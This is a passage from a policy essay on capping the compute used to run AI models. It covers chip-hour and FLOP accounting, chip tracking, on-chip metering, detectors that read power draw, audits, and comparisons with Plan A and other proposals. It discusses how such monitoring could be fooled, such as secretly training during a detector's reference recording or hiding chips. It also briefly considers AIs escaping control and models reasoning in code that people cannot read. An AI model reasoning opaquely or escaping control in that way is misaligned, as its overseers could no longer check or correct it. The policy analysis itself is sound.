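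How many copies of a model a budget allows can also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. A model needs roughly the same number of operations per token at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, but an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore run twice as many copies under a chip-hour budget, but no more under a budget that counts operations. If the regulator counts each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, as American export rules in effect do when they rate chips, the number of copies doubles under an operation budget as well. The law should also cover operations on whole numbers, which chips can use to run models but which are not, strictly speaking, floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53 counts both kinds.

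Large developers use several kinds of chip, so someone has to set conversion rates between them. Dean and Larsen want companies to convert everything into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the rates they use. By the estimate in the first section, 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips equal 200,000 H100s, so a company that counted each Trainium 2 as half an H100 would undercount by 50,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator could avoid arguments by setting the rates itself, with one set for training and another for inference, since memory matters more for inference.

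Token records can be used to check chip-hours. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s reports using 10²⁶ FLOP in a year to run a model with a trillion parameters. Each token takes about 2×10¹² FLOP, so the developer should have records of about 50 trillion tokens, and at 10 per cent utilisation the work should have taken 139 million chip-hours. If the data centre recorded 400 million chip-hours of inference instead, an auditor could ask whether utilisation was only about 3.5 per cent or the developer did more computation than it reported.

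Idle chips need checking too, because a company could report working chips as idle. Dean and Larsen count as idle any compute that is switched off or not in use, including spares, chips under repair and new racks not yet in service. Idle compute makes up 7 per cent of the total in both of their examples. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, that is 70,000, enough to run about 3 million copies at 10 tokens a second. The regulator could count every installed chip as working unless the company, which holds the records, proved otherwise.

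### Inference that produces training data

Some inference produces text for training other models, and *Keep the Future Human* sets out detailed rules for counting compute when one model is used to train another. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the small model's training compute includes the large one's. Compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data also counts. If a developer trains several models and a person discards some of them, the compute used to train the discarded ones does not count towards the model that remains.

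These rules suit a limit on a single model or output, but a regulator can't add up the results to get a total. Under Aguirre's definition, the compute behind an answer includes all the training of the model that gave it. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and answers a billion questions, adding up the compute behind each answer counts the training run a billion times and gives at least 10³⁵ FLOP.

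A deployment-compute budget would work better if it counted each operation once, in the period when it ran. The regulator could then mark any inference that fed into training and count it towards any training cap as well. Dean and Larsen's categories allow for this. They separate out the customer traffic that a company later trains on, and they class a model's attempts during reinforcement learning as internal inference, so a developer couldn't leave those attempts out of an inference budget by calling them training.

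A regulator also has to decide whether safety tests count towards the limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting the compute used to develop a model. It says that a standard should be practical and hard to game, and should not penalise responsible risk management. The last two aims conflict here, because exempting safety tests avoids penalising them but gives developers a reason to describe other work as testing. A small separate allowance for safety testing, with a fixed maximum, would limit how much other work developers could exempt this way.

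### Who pays when a cloud company runs the model?

If a cloud company runs another developer's model on its chips and sells the service to customers, the regulator could count the compute as used by the cloud company, the developer or the customer.

The computing used to run a proprietary model should usually count against the developer's budget, because the developer decides who may run the model and can write limits into its contracts. If it counted against the cloud companies' budgets instead, a developer could license its model to five of them and use part of each one's budget. When another company adapts a proprietary model through the developer's own service, the use would still count against the developer's budget.

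The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has no such control, so the compute should count towards the budget of whoever runs the model. If a customer rents bare chips and chooses what to run on them, the compute should count towards the customer's budget.

Only the cloud company can see all the chip-hours used in its buildings, so it should report them, whoever pays for them. Aguirre similarly wants the custodian of AI hardware to report the total computation it performs. If every chip-hour has to appear on exactly one account, the regulator can compare the sum of the accounts with the most the chips could have done. Companies under common ownership would have to share a budget, because otherwise a developer could get more compute by setting up subsidiaries. Compute rented by foreigners should generally count towards the national budget of the user's country, for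 the reasons given in the previous section.

### Why a fixed budget loosens

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A computing budget of 10²⁶ FLOP a year can run 160,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model today. If the number of equally capable copies also rose 13-fold a year, the same budget could run 27 million after two years.

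The real increase would probably be much smaller. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and higher utilisation, which don't allow more work under a limit that counts operations performed. If together they account for a factor of 1.5 a year, the remaining gain is 8.7-fold a year, or 75-fold over two years. In addition, the 13-fold figure is for the cost of completing a task, so some of the gain would appear as more work from each copy rather than more copies.

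Benchmarks can also exaggerate the trend, because it is easier to train a small model to do well on a particular science test than to give it every ability of a larger one. And customers tend to move to the best models, which may need at least as much compute per token as their predecessors.

Counting agents provides a more direct measure. If the number that a given amount of compute can run kept growing 1.8-fold a year, as it did over the past year, a fixed budget would allow about three times as many after two years, rising from 160,000 to roughly 500,000. Threefold and 169-fold growth are far enough apart that a legislature shouldn't write a yearly adjustment into law and leave it unrevised. The yearly cut of 43 per cent from the previous section would offset the slower trend, but the faster one would require a cut of 92 per cent.

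A regulator could instead adjust the budget for measured gains in efficiency, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. Each year it would give a fixed set of tasks to the most efficient models that could do them. If the average task took 10¹⁵ FLOP one year and 2×10¹⁴ the next, the budget would fall to a fifth, and developers could still do as much work of that kind as before. But developers would want to keep their most efficient models out of the test, so the regulator would need access to models they use only internally. Companies would also oppose any large cut that left expensive chips idle.

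Aguirre would leave such adjustments to an international agency's judgement, and the agency could also raise the limits if AI turned out to be provably safe. This approach is more flexible than an index but gives companies and governments more opportunity to lobby.

### Registering and locating chips

Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips requires verified accounts of how companies use their compute, because a company can evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Those accounts depend on knowing which chips exist and who has them.

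AI chips would be easier to track than most goods because their production is concentrated. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations. A regulator could record each chip when it leaves the factory and require its owners to report any sale, move or disposal.

Some chips would still go missing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American policymakers are increasingly interested in checking where chips are after they are sold. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This method gives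 only a rough location, which anyone who extracts the key can fake, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

Most existing chips would be easy to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of them. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records from Nvidia and TSMC would help to locate the rest. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres, which auditors from either country could inspect. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

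### Counting what the chips do

The simplest records to use are cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips each customer used and for how long. That is most of what a regulator needs to check use against a budget. Governments have also considered making cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Ansari points out that this is harder for inference than for training. Training customers are usually large and easy to identify, and they book chips for long periods, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. A customer can also spread requests over many accounts. This matters less if the budget applies to the developer, because all the requests count towards the same total.

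On-chip metering would let a regulator rely less on company records. Each chip would count its own operations and regularly send out a signed total. In Aguirre's version, any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would send data on its activity to a remote "governor" and could keep computing only with the governor's permission. Aguirre thinks that manufacturers could add many of the required features to existing chips through software updates, but that a lasting solution needs new hardware. This kind of metering is among the least developed tools that governments might want for a treaty.

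A regulator can also take measurements from outside the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil (a loop of wire that fits around a cable) to record 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a chip as it trained models, ran them or sat idle. Kimpson showed a detector examples of only idling and inference, then had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator switched back and forth between training and permitted inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

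It raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is weak evidence of the rate, but if a million chips each raised false alarms that often, inspectors would receive about 2.7 million a day. They would have to look for chips that set off alarms repeatedly.

A more serious weakness is that the detector relies on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign that something is wrong.

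Kimpson's detector would help to enforce a ban on training, but it wouldn't show that a developer had exceeded a deployment-compute budget, because the extra inference looks just like the permitted inference. To catch the excess, inspectors would have to use the current to measure how many hours each chip was busy and compare the total with the developer's report.

Much other work on verification has the same limitation. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes methods for checking that monitored chips run only permitted models. For example, an inspector might recompute a random sample of a developer's answers to see whether the declared model produced them. This shows which model was running, but the developer could answer a million more requests without declaring them. Lui notes that such methods need to be combined with measures to account for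 undeclared computation.

When a compute budget relies on token records, it helps to know which model produced each answer. A developer that reports a 100-billion-parameter model but runs one with a trillion parameters uses ten times the compute it declares. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular response. The developer first commits to a model and can then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check that companies obey rules on the pace of AI development.

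Limits on data traffic could cap output directly, though only roughly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests preventing training by fitting taps to the cables between server racks and checking that they carry less than, for instance, 100 kilobytes a second. A token takes up about four bytes, so this would limit each rack of around 100 H100-equivalents to 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 2,500 copies of a model sending out 10 tokens a second each. But reasoning tokens that stayed inside the rack would not count, so a developer could run many more copies if most of their tokens were of this kind.

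### Auditing a developer's accounts

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would keep a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. For inference, it would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was used for training. When an agent started another job, the two entries would be linked, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its source. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into categories.

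The company would publish the totals, its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen want it to publish all this in documents where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in something with stronger liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect the penalties to make chief executives check their staff's figures more carefully.

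They concede that the basic system would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure. That figure is a forecast rather than the result of real audits. If the 6 per cent is a share of only the inference a developer reports under a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, the error is enough to run about 9,500 copies of a trillion-parameter model. If it is a share of everything the developer's chips could do, the error is much larger relative to a tight budget. A developer with 100,000 H100s at 10 per cent utilisation can perform 6.3×10²⁶ FLOP a year, and 6 per cent of that is 38 per cent of the budget.

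A single limit on all inference would be easier to audit than Dean and Larsen's cap. The auditor would still have to tell inference from training, but would no longer have to tell capabilities research from other research, a distinction for which Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. The auditor could still miss work that outsiders do for a company on their own chips. Dean and Larsen worry most about this gap and the lack of a crisp definition.

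The United Nations brief says that company reporting doesn't replace outside oversight, and recommends protecting employees who speak out about their employers' AI work. Hiding a large amount of inference would require the help of engineers, data-centre staff and probably accountants, any of whom might report it. If AI agents did more of this work, fewer people would know enough to report it.

### How well would the tools withstand cheating?

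Ansari's 2026 review rates twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Each gets one of four ratings:

- currently deployable, if a major provider already uses the underlying technology
- near-term, if it needs two or three years of further work
- requires research, if important parts are missing and might take five to ten years
- speculative, if it exists only as an academic idea

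Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms have the top rating, which means that a company already uses the technology commercially for some purpose. The technology may still not be reliable enough for a regulator. A billing system that counts tokens could get the top rating even if its owner could easily alter the records.

Ansari considers four groups that might try to defeat each mechanism: developers, companies that deploy models, users and people who modify models, each at three levels of capability. The mechanisms are adequate if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings involve some judgement, though a second rater who scored seven of the mechanisms agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two.

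A domestic budget for commercial developers is much more practical than a treaty between rival states. A company has to deal with auditors, courts and its own employees, and it usually doesn't control the factory, the power supply and the police. A state might control all three, and could also exempt its military from the count.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Better tools would let countries switch the data centres back on. A deployment-compute budget needs those tools from the start, because it must allow some use and prevent the rest.

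*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* questions whether Plan A could have the monitoring tools in time. The scenario goes from early prototypes to monitoring about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute in roughly three years, but the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or behind schedule. The essay adds that even with the best monitoring, each country would still have to trust something, such as the other's initial declaration of its chips. Kimpson's experiment, in which one dishonest recording defeated the detector, is a small example of that problem.

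### Chips that nobody declares

If 1.5 per cent of today's chips escaped tracking, they would amount to between 300,000 and 660,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which of Epoch AI's totals is right. No single party would hold them all. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before a deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. One branch of the Plan A scenario assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

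The group is mainly worried that a secret project might build a more capable AI. It estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a secret project will go undetected and develop AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040. Such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, and it couldn't easily use the legal AIs for its research because monitors would notice.

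The same 500,000 chips look like a bigger threat to a limit on copies. By the estimates used earlier, they could run 23 million copies at 10 tokens a second, or between 120,000 and 600,000 demanding agents. At 10 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 3×10²⁷ FLOP a year, 30 times a budget of 10²⁶. They would hardly matter under Plan A's much looser cap of 5 billion American chips in 2032. Hiding chips gains a party more when the budget is tighter, so a government that wants a very low limit needs better tracking.

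### Open models and privacy

People can run open-weight models on their own hardware, where no cloud company keeps records. Ansari rates only models served by major commercial providers, and treats private hardware as a gap in coverage. Someone who modifies an open model can also remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Controls outside the model, such as counting chip-hours, can still work after that, but the count works only in a data centre that reports to the regulator.

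Small private users would matter little to a budget meant to prevent millions of copies from working together. If DeepSeek V4 Pro runs as efficiently as Li and Bye's estimate implies, one H100 can run about 14 agents that use the model, and 16 H100s can run around 220. Regulators could exempt clusters of that size and concentrate on large ones. But a few hundred agents may be plenty for a cyberattack, and thousands of exempt owners could in principle pool their chips.

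Astral Codex Ten responds to the fear of a surveillance state by pointing out that Plan A focuses on specialised AI chips. A rule that covered every home computer would be far more intrusive. An H100, one of these specialised chips, costs about $40,000, so anyone with a cheaper device can be fairly sure that it doesn't contain one. Hundreds of ordinary chips combined are a poor substitute, because they have limited memory and passing data between them causes delays.

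Privacy is a bigger concern in commercial data centres. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests, unlike monitoring a training run, affects users directly, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology. Many people ask AI systems about their health, work or legal problems. Dean and Larsen's database would keep transcripts of conversations, except for customers whose contracts forbid the company to retain them. Auditors would have less evidence about what those customers were doing, including whether any were doing research for the company.

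A budget on the total needs much less of this information. The regulator has to know how many chip-hours a developer used, but not what anyone asked. Every refinement requires more information. If research and customer service have separate limits, someone has to classify the work, and if foreign use counts against the budget of the user's country, providers have to establish where their users are. Companies could do this sorting inside their own systems and give the regulator only totals, while auditors examine a small random sample of requests under strict confidentiality rules. That would protect most users' privacy, but it would also make it easier for a company to hide a forbidden project among millions of ordinary requests.

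## Is limiting the total better than the alternatives?

The answer depends on how fast algorithms improve without more compute, whether models with limited abilities stay limited, and whether rival countries would accept unequal shares of compute, all of which are uncertain. Plan A would let the world's compute grow enormously and slow the discovery of better algorithms instead, while some of its allies would do the reverse. Others would stop new models but not limit the use of existing ones, regulate only what people do with AI, or have democracies build as many chips as they can.

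| Approach | More capable models | Copies at work |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Arrive slowly, mostly through more compute | Grow enormously |
| Tight chip supply | Arrive slowly, through better algorithms | Grow as software improves |
| MIRI's draft | Stop | No limit for existing models |
| Rules about use | No limit | No limit for permitted uses |
| Competition with rivals | As soon as possible | As many as possible |
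| Deployment-compute budget | No limit | Capped |

### More chips or better algorithms

Plan A favors improving AI through more compute mainly because of secret projects, which can copy leaked algorithms but not chips. One reader questioned why the scenario's secret Chinese project, with its 500,000 H100-equivalents, would need more than ten years for work that leading companies could finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and that the secret project has only about a two-hundredth of what legal research has. By 2032, the American limit alone is 10,000 times the project's stock. That growth makes whatever the project builds less of a threat to everyone else, though it doesn't slow the project down.

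A secret project might still discover a radically better design. In the comments on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a defender of the plan replies that sudden breakthroughs that need far less compute than the leading companies use have been rare.

Plan A would slow algorithmic progress partly by making companies publish their research, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries they must give away. But researchers like to publish, and DeepMind and OpenAI attracted many of them early on by letting them do so, so the requirement could also draw researchers into the field. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong post, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found this objection compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

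In the same discussion, in July 2026, a critic of Plan A argued for the reverse approach. The critic, a staff member at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had worked on Plan A for months and admired it. They prefer either a much longer shutdown or "Plan A*", a variant in which governments tightly restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve at whatever pace is still possible. They think this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. One person replied that the variant is among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

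Governments are also better at controlling objects than ideas. Another participant imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about new training data. Its model seems slightly cleverer, though no benchmark proves it. The American regulator has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The participant doubts that rules on algorithms could slow their progress by more than a factor of two.

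The same participant proposes destroying many existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. If the agreement later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. David Krueger, an AI researcher, makes a similar proposal in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* and points out that the main parts of the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany.

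The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make secret projects more dangerous. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in a world full of legal chips, but if there were none, it could spend ten years improving its algorithms and come close to automating AI research. The participant answered that spies would probably find such a project, that its chips would wear out, and that a secret AI would struggle to take power without many chips and robots to seize.

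Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on the danger of Plan A's growing chip stock, also leans towards freezing hardware first. The strength of his argument depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent the explosion, and the risk of extinction is only 10 per cent, building more chips could make things much worse.

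Davidson sees two drawbacks to relying on software. Better algorithms can leak to secret projects, although legal projects could reduce this risk by favouring algorithms that work well only with huge amounts of compute. Smaller models with cleverer software might also reason in an internal code that people can't read, whereas large models can reason in plain words.

### How much algorithms depend on compute

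If better algorithms come mainly from having more compute, a limit on chips slows algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that better algorithms for pretraining have come mainly from more compute, drawing on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The essay measures an algorithm by how much compute it saves in reaching the same result. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more as models get bigger. It needed about a sixth of the compute of the design it replaced in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a 28th in runs of 10¹⁷.

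Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient at the scale leading developers used, doubling in efficiency roughly every seven months. In training runs that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from switching to the Transformer.

These rates can be used to roughly check the critic's range of 15 to 30 years. In Plan A, the largest training runs grow a million-fold, from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, when AI matches top human experts. Better algorithms alone would take about 22 years to produce a gain that large at the 13-month pace, which is within the critic's range, but less than 12 years at the seven-month pace, which is below it.

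*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models an even closer link. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. In the paper's model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. If the time horizon had been doubling every six months, halving the growth rate of compute would make the next doubling take a year, and stopping compute growth would stop the time horizon from growing.

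But Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI could not rapidly improve its own software without more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds that the first systems able to automate AI development fully might produce dramatically better ones within months, using a fixed amount of compute. The need to run experiments and train each new generation would slow them down, but the paper describes plausible ways around both problems. If it is right, a limit on chips gains much less than 15 years once AI can do the research.

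The past may also be a poor guide because more compute can make new algorithms worth using. Forethought notes that even a badly built Transformer would now beat the older design by about 100 times, so researchers would find it hard to miss. If other algorithms behave the same way, Plan A has a serious problem, because its growing training runs would make them easier to discover while governments were trying to hold them back.

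The same evidence strengthens the case for the training cap in MIRI's draft agreement. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could after ten years build a model that would take 6×10²⁸ FLOP today. If the compute needed instead halves every 13 months, the developer could match only a model that takes about 6×10²⁶ FLOP today, so the cap would last longer and governments would have less reason to ban research.

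A fixed supply of chips is much less effective at limiting copies. If the number of agents per unit of compute kept growing 1.8-fold a year, as it did over the past year, the same chips could run about 6,700 times as many agents after 15 years as they can now. Even if scarce compute halved the pace of software progress, the chips could run about 80 times as many as now.

### Running the models that already exist

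People who agree with MIRI think stopping new capabilities matters far more than limiting use. One of them, in the AI Futures Project discussion, puts the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of human control at 98 per cent if leading companies carry on as they are. The commenter wants a ban on new models but would let people keep running the ones already in wide use, since these probably won't contribute to a loss of control "no matter how those models are combined or configured".

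Nate Soares of MIRI has doubts about Plan A for a related reason. Mowshowitz quotes Soares as expecting that people who work with AIs on AI safety will probably settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. Soares still thinks that attempting Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to shut down AI development.

Letting existing models run without limit is safe only if they don't become much more capable than they are now. Companies have run them in huge numbers without anything close to an AI takeover, which is some evidence that they won't. But people can get more from a model after its training ends by giving it better tools, letting it reason for longer or organising its copies into teams. One other participant in the discussion fears that newly published techniques could make existing open models dangerous. Another expects companies under a pause to work on making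 current models cheaper and building better software around them.

A limit on the total computing power used to run models would provide some protection if somebody found a way to make large teams of old models dangerous, because fewer copies would be available. It would do little if the technique made even a handful of copies dangerous.

Existing models might also add to the danger indirectly. A commenter on Forethought's essay argues that today's language models learn difficult new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion, but that revenue from them pays for a vast stock of chips. If somebody later discovers a better kind of AI, the chips to run it will already exist. On this view, limiting compute makes sense even if every model now in use is harmless.

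### Rules about use

A budget counts a FLOP the same whether it is used to attack a hospital or to mark homework. A binding budget would therefore deprive people of useful services, including some that carry almost no risk. Rules about uses and users can forbid the attack without restricting the homework marking. Governments already regulate AI partly in this way. Breaking into a computer system is a crime whatever software the attacker uses, and the EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets stricter rules for others, such as hiring.

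Ramez Naam, who doubts that large numbers of agents will produce superintelligence, would not limit total compute. Mowshowitz quotes Naam's argument that Plan A's controls violate at least the spirit of the US First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule but thinks it would bring about such rule. Naam would rely instead on outside audits, more transparency, and competition between many companies and governments. Naam would change position if there were evidence that AI could improve very rapidly, escape control and act against people's interests.

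Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, says that people's reactions to such plans depend on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments. Mowshowitz replies that most people who call compute controls authoritarian don't expect superintelligence soon. But some supporters of restraint share part of that concern. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development.

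A budget intrudes less on privacy than rules about use, because a regulator can count chip-hours without reading anyone's requests. The regulator could also ignore most home computers. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run spread across many sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. Home computers are more useful for running models than for training them, because copies don't have to constantly exchange data, but each computer can run only a small model or a few copies.

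Rules about use also work badly when the harm comes from many lawful uses. A government that replaces its officials with a million copies of a model may not break any rule, since each copy does ordinary office work. Such rules would not stop a government that exempted itself, or an AI that had escaped its developer's control. They are most useful against crimes like hacking and fraud, where a limit on total computing power does very little.

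Governments may need both a limit on total compute and rules about how it is used. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make all use of compute visible, but says almost nothing about how governments would decide which uses to permit. A deployment-compute budget avoids some of those decisions by letting developers choose how to use their share, but not all of them, because a developer might use its whole share for risky research.

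In a proposal quoted by Mowshowitz, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about the danger settle on warning signs now, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or a terrible pandemic, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of these signs appear. A legislature could similarly write a computing budget that takes effect only after certain events. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology would then think they were giving up little. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep such a promise, because people have already passed several supposed red lines in AI without much reaction.

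### Competition with China

The Carnegie Endowment's "Compute Coalition" (June 2026) and Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition between the United States and China argue that democracies need more compute than their rivals. They treat the number of AI copies a country can run as a source of national strength, as Parrack does in arguing for letting American developers serve more customers. On this view, a country that limits that number when its rivals don't makes itself weaker relative to them.

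This is a strong argument against an American budget that China doesn't match. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, by the figures given earlier. If it alone cut its use to a third, its advantage would fall to about 2.4 to one, while the same cut by both countries would leave the advantage unchanged. The argument is weaker against limits on research, so Anthropic can make it without contradicting its chief executive's call for a delay before new models help with AI research.

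An agreement would preserve the American lead only if China accepted a smaller share. Mowshowitz reports one commentator's view that China might agree to equality with the United States but not to a treaty that made it permanently second. Another says the United States would insist on staying ahead. If both are right, there may be no deal that both would sign. Mowshowitz thinks agreement would be hard but not hopeless, since countries have often signed treaties that looked impossible until shortly before.

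In the AI Futures Project discussion, a reader asks why China's leaders would accept a deal that makes ordinary citizens richer but reduces the leaders' own power. The reply is that they would otherwise probably lose the race to superintelligence, and could then lose their power or their lives. That gives them a reason to settle for less than equality, but only if they believe that superintelligence is coming and that they would lose the race. According to the reply, the Chinese government currently treats AI only as an important economic and military technology.

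Davidson worries about the opposite problem, that a deal would give China too much. Under Plan A, China nearly catches up with the United States in compute and can read all its published algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China's greater industrial strength might let it win the race, and Davidson fears this would end in a single global dictatorship. Davidson doesn't think the objection is decisive, because the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

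### Politics in 2026

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. An agreement with China on national budgets would need the president's support, so it is very unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Congress could impose a budget on American developers without a treaty, but if Trump vetoed the bill, it would need a two-thirds vote in each house to become law. States can restrict developers within their borders, as California may do for recursive self-improvement, but they can't set a national total.

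Many critics reject a slowdown on other grounds. Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks what researchers could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if AI development had paused in 2023. He argues that safety has improved alongside capability, and that companies will keep working on it because customers want AI they can control. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that the plan would let AI advance quickly to the level of top human experts before pausing. Tabarrok's objection applies less to a deployment-compute budget, because researchers could still build and study new models under it.

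Political opinion can change quickly. Mowshowitz compares plans for AI with the lockdowns and cash payments of the Covid pandemic, which few people would have thought possible in January 2020. He adds that the American government's response to Mythos would have seemed unbelievable a few months earlier. Plan A doesn't assume early action. In its scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the deal with China comes the following year.

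That may be too late. In the July discussion, one of the plan's authors gave a median forecast of 2028 or 2029 for advanced AI. Waiting would also mean giving up more under a national budget. If American compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the country will have about seven times as much to limit when the next president takes office as it does today.
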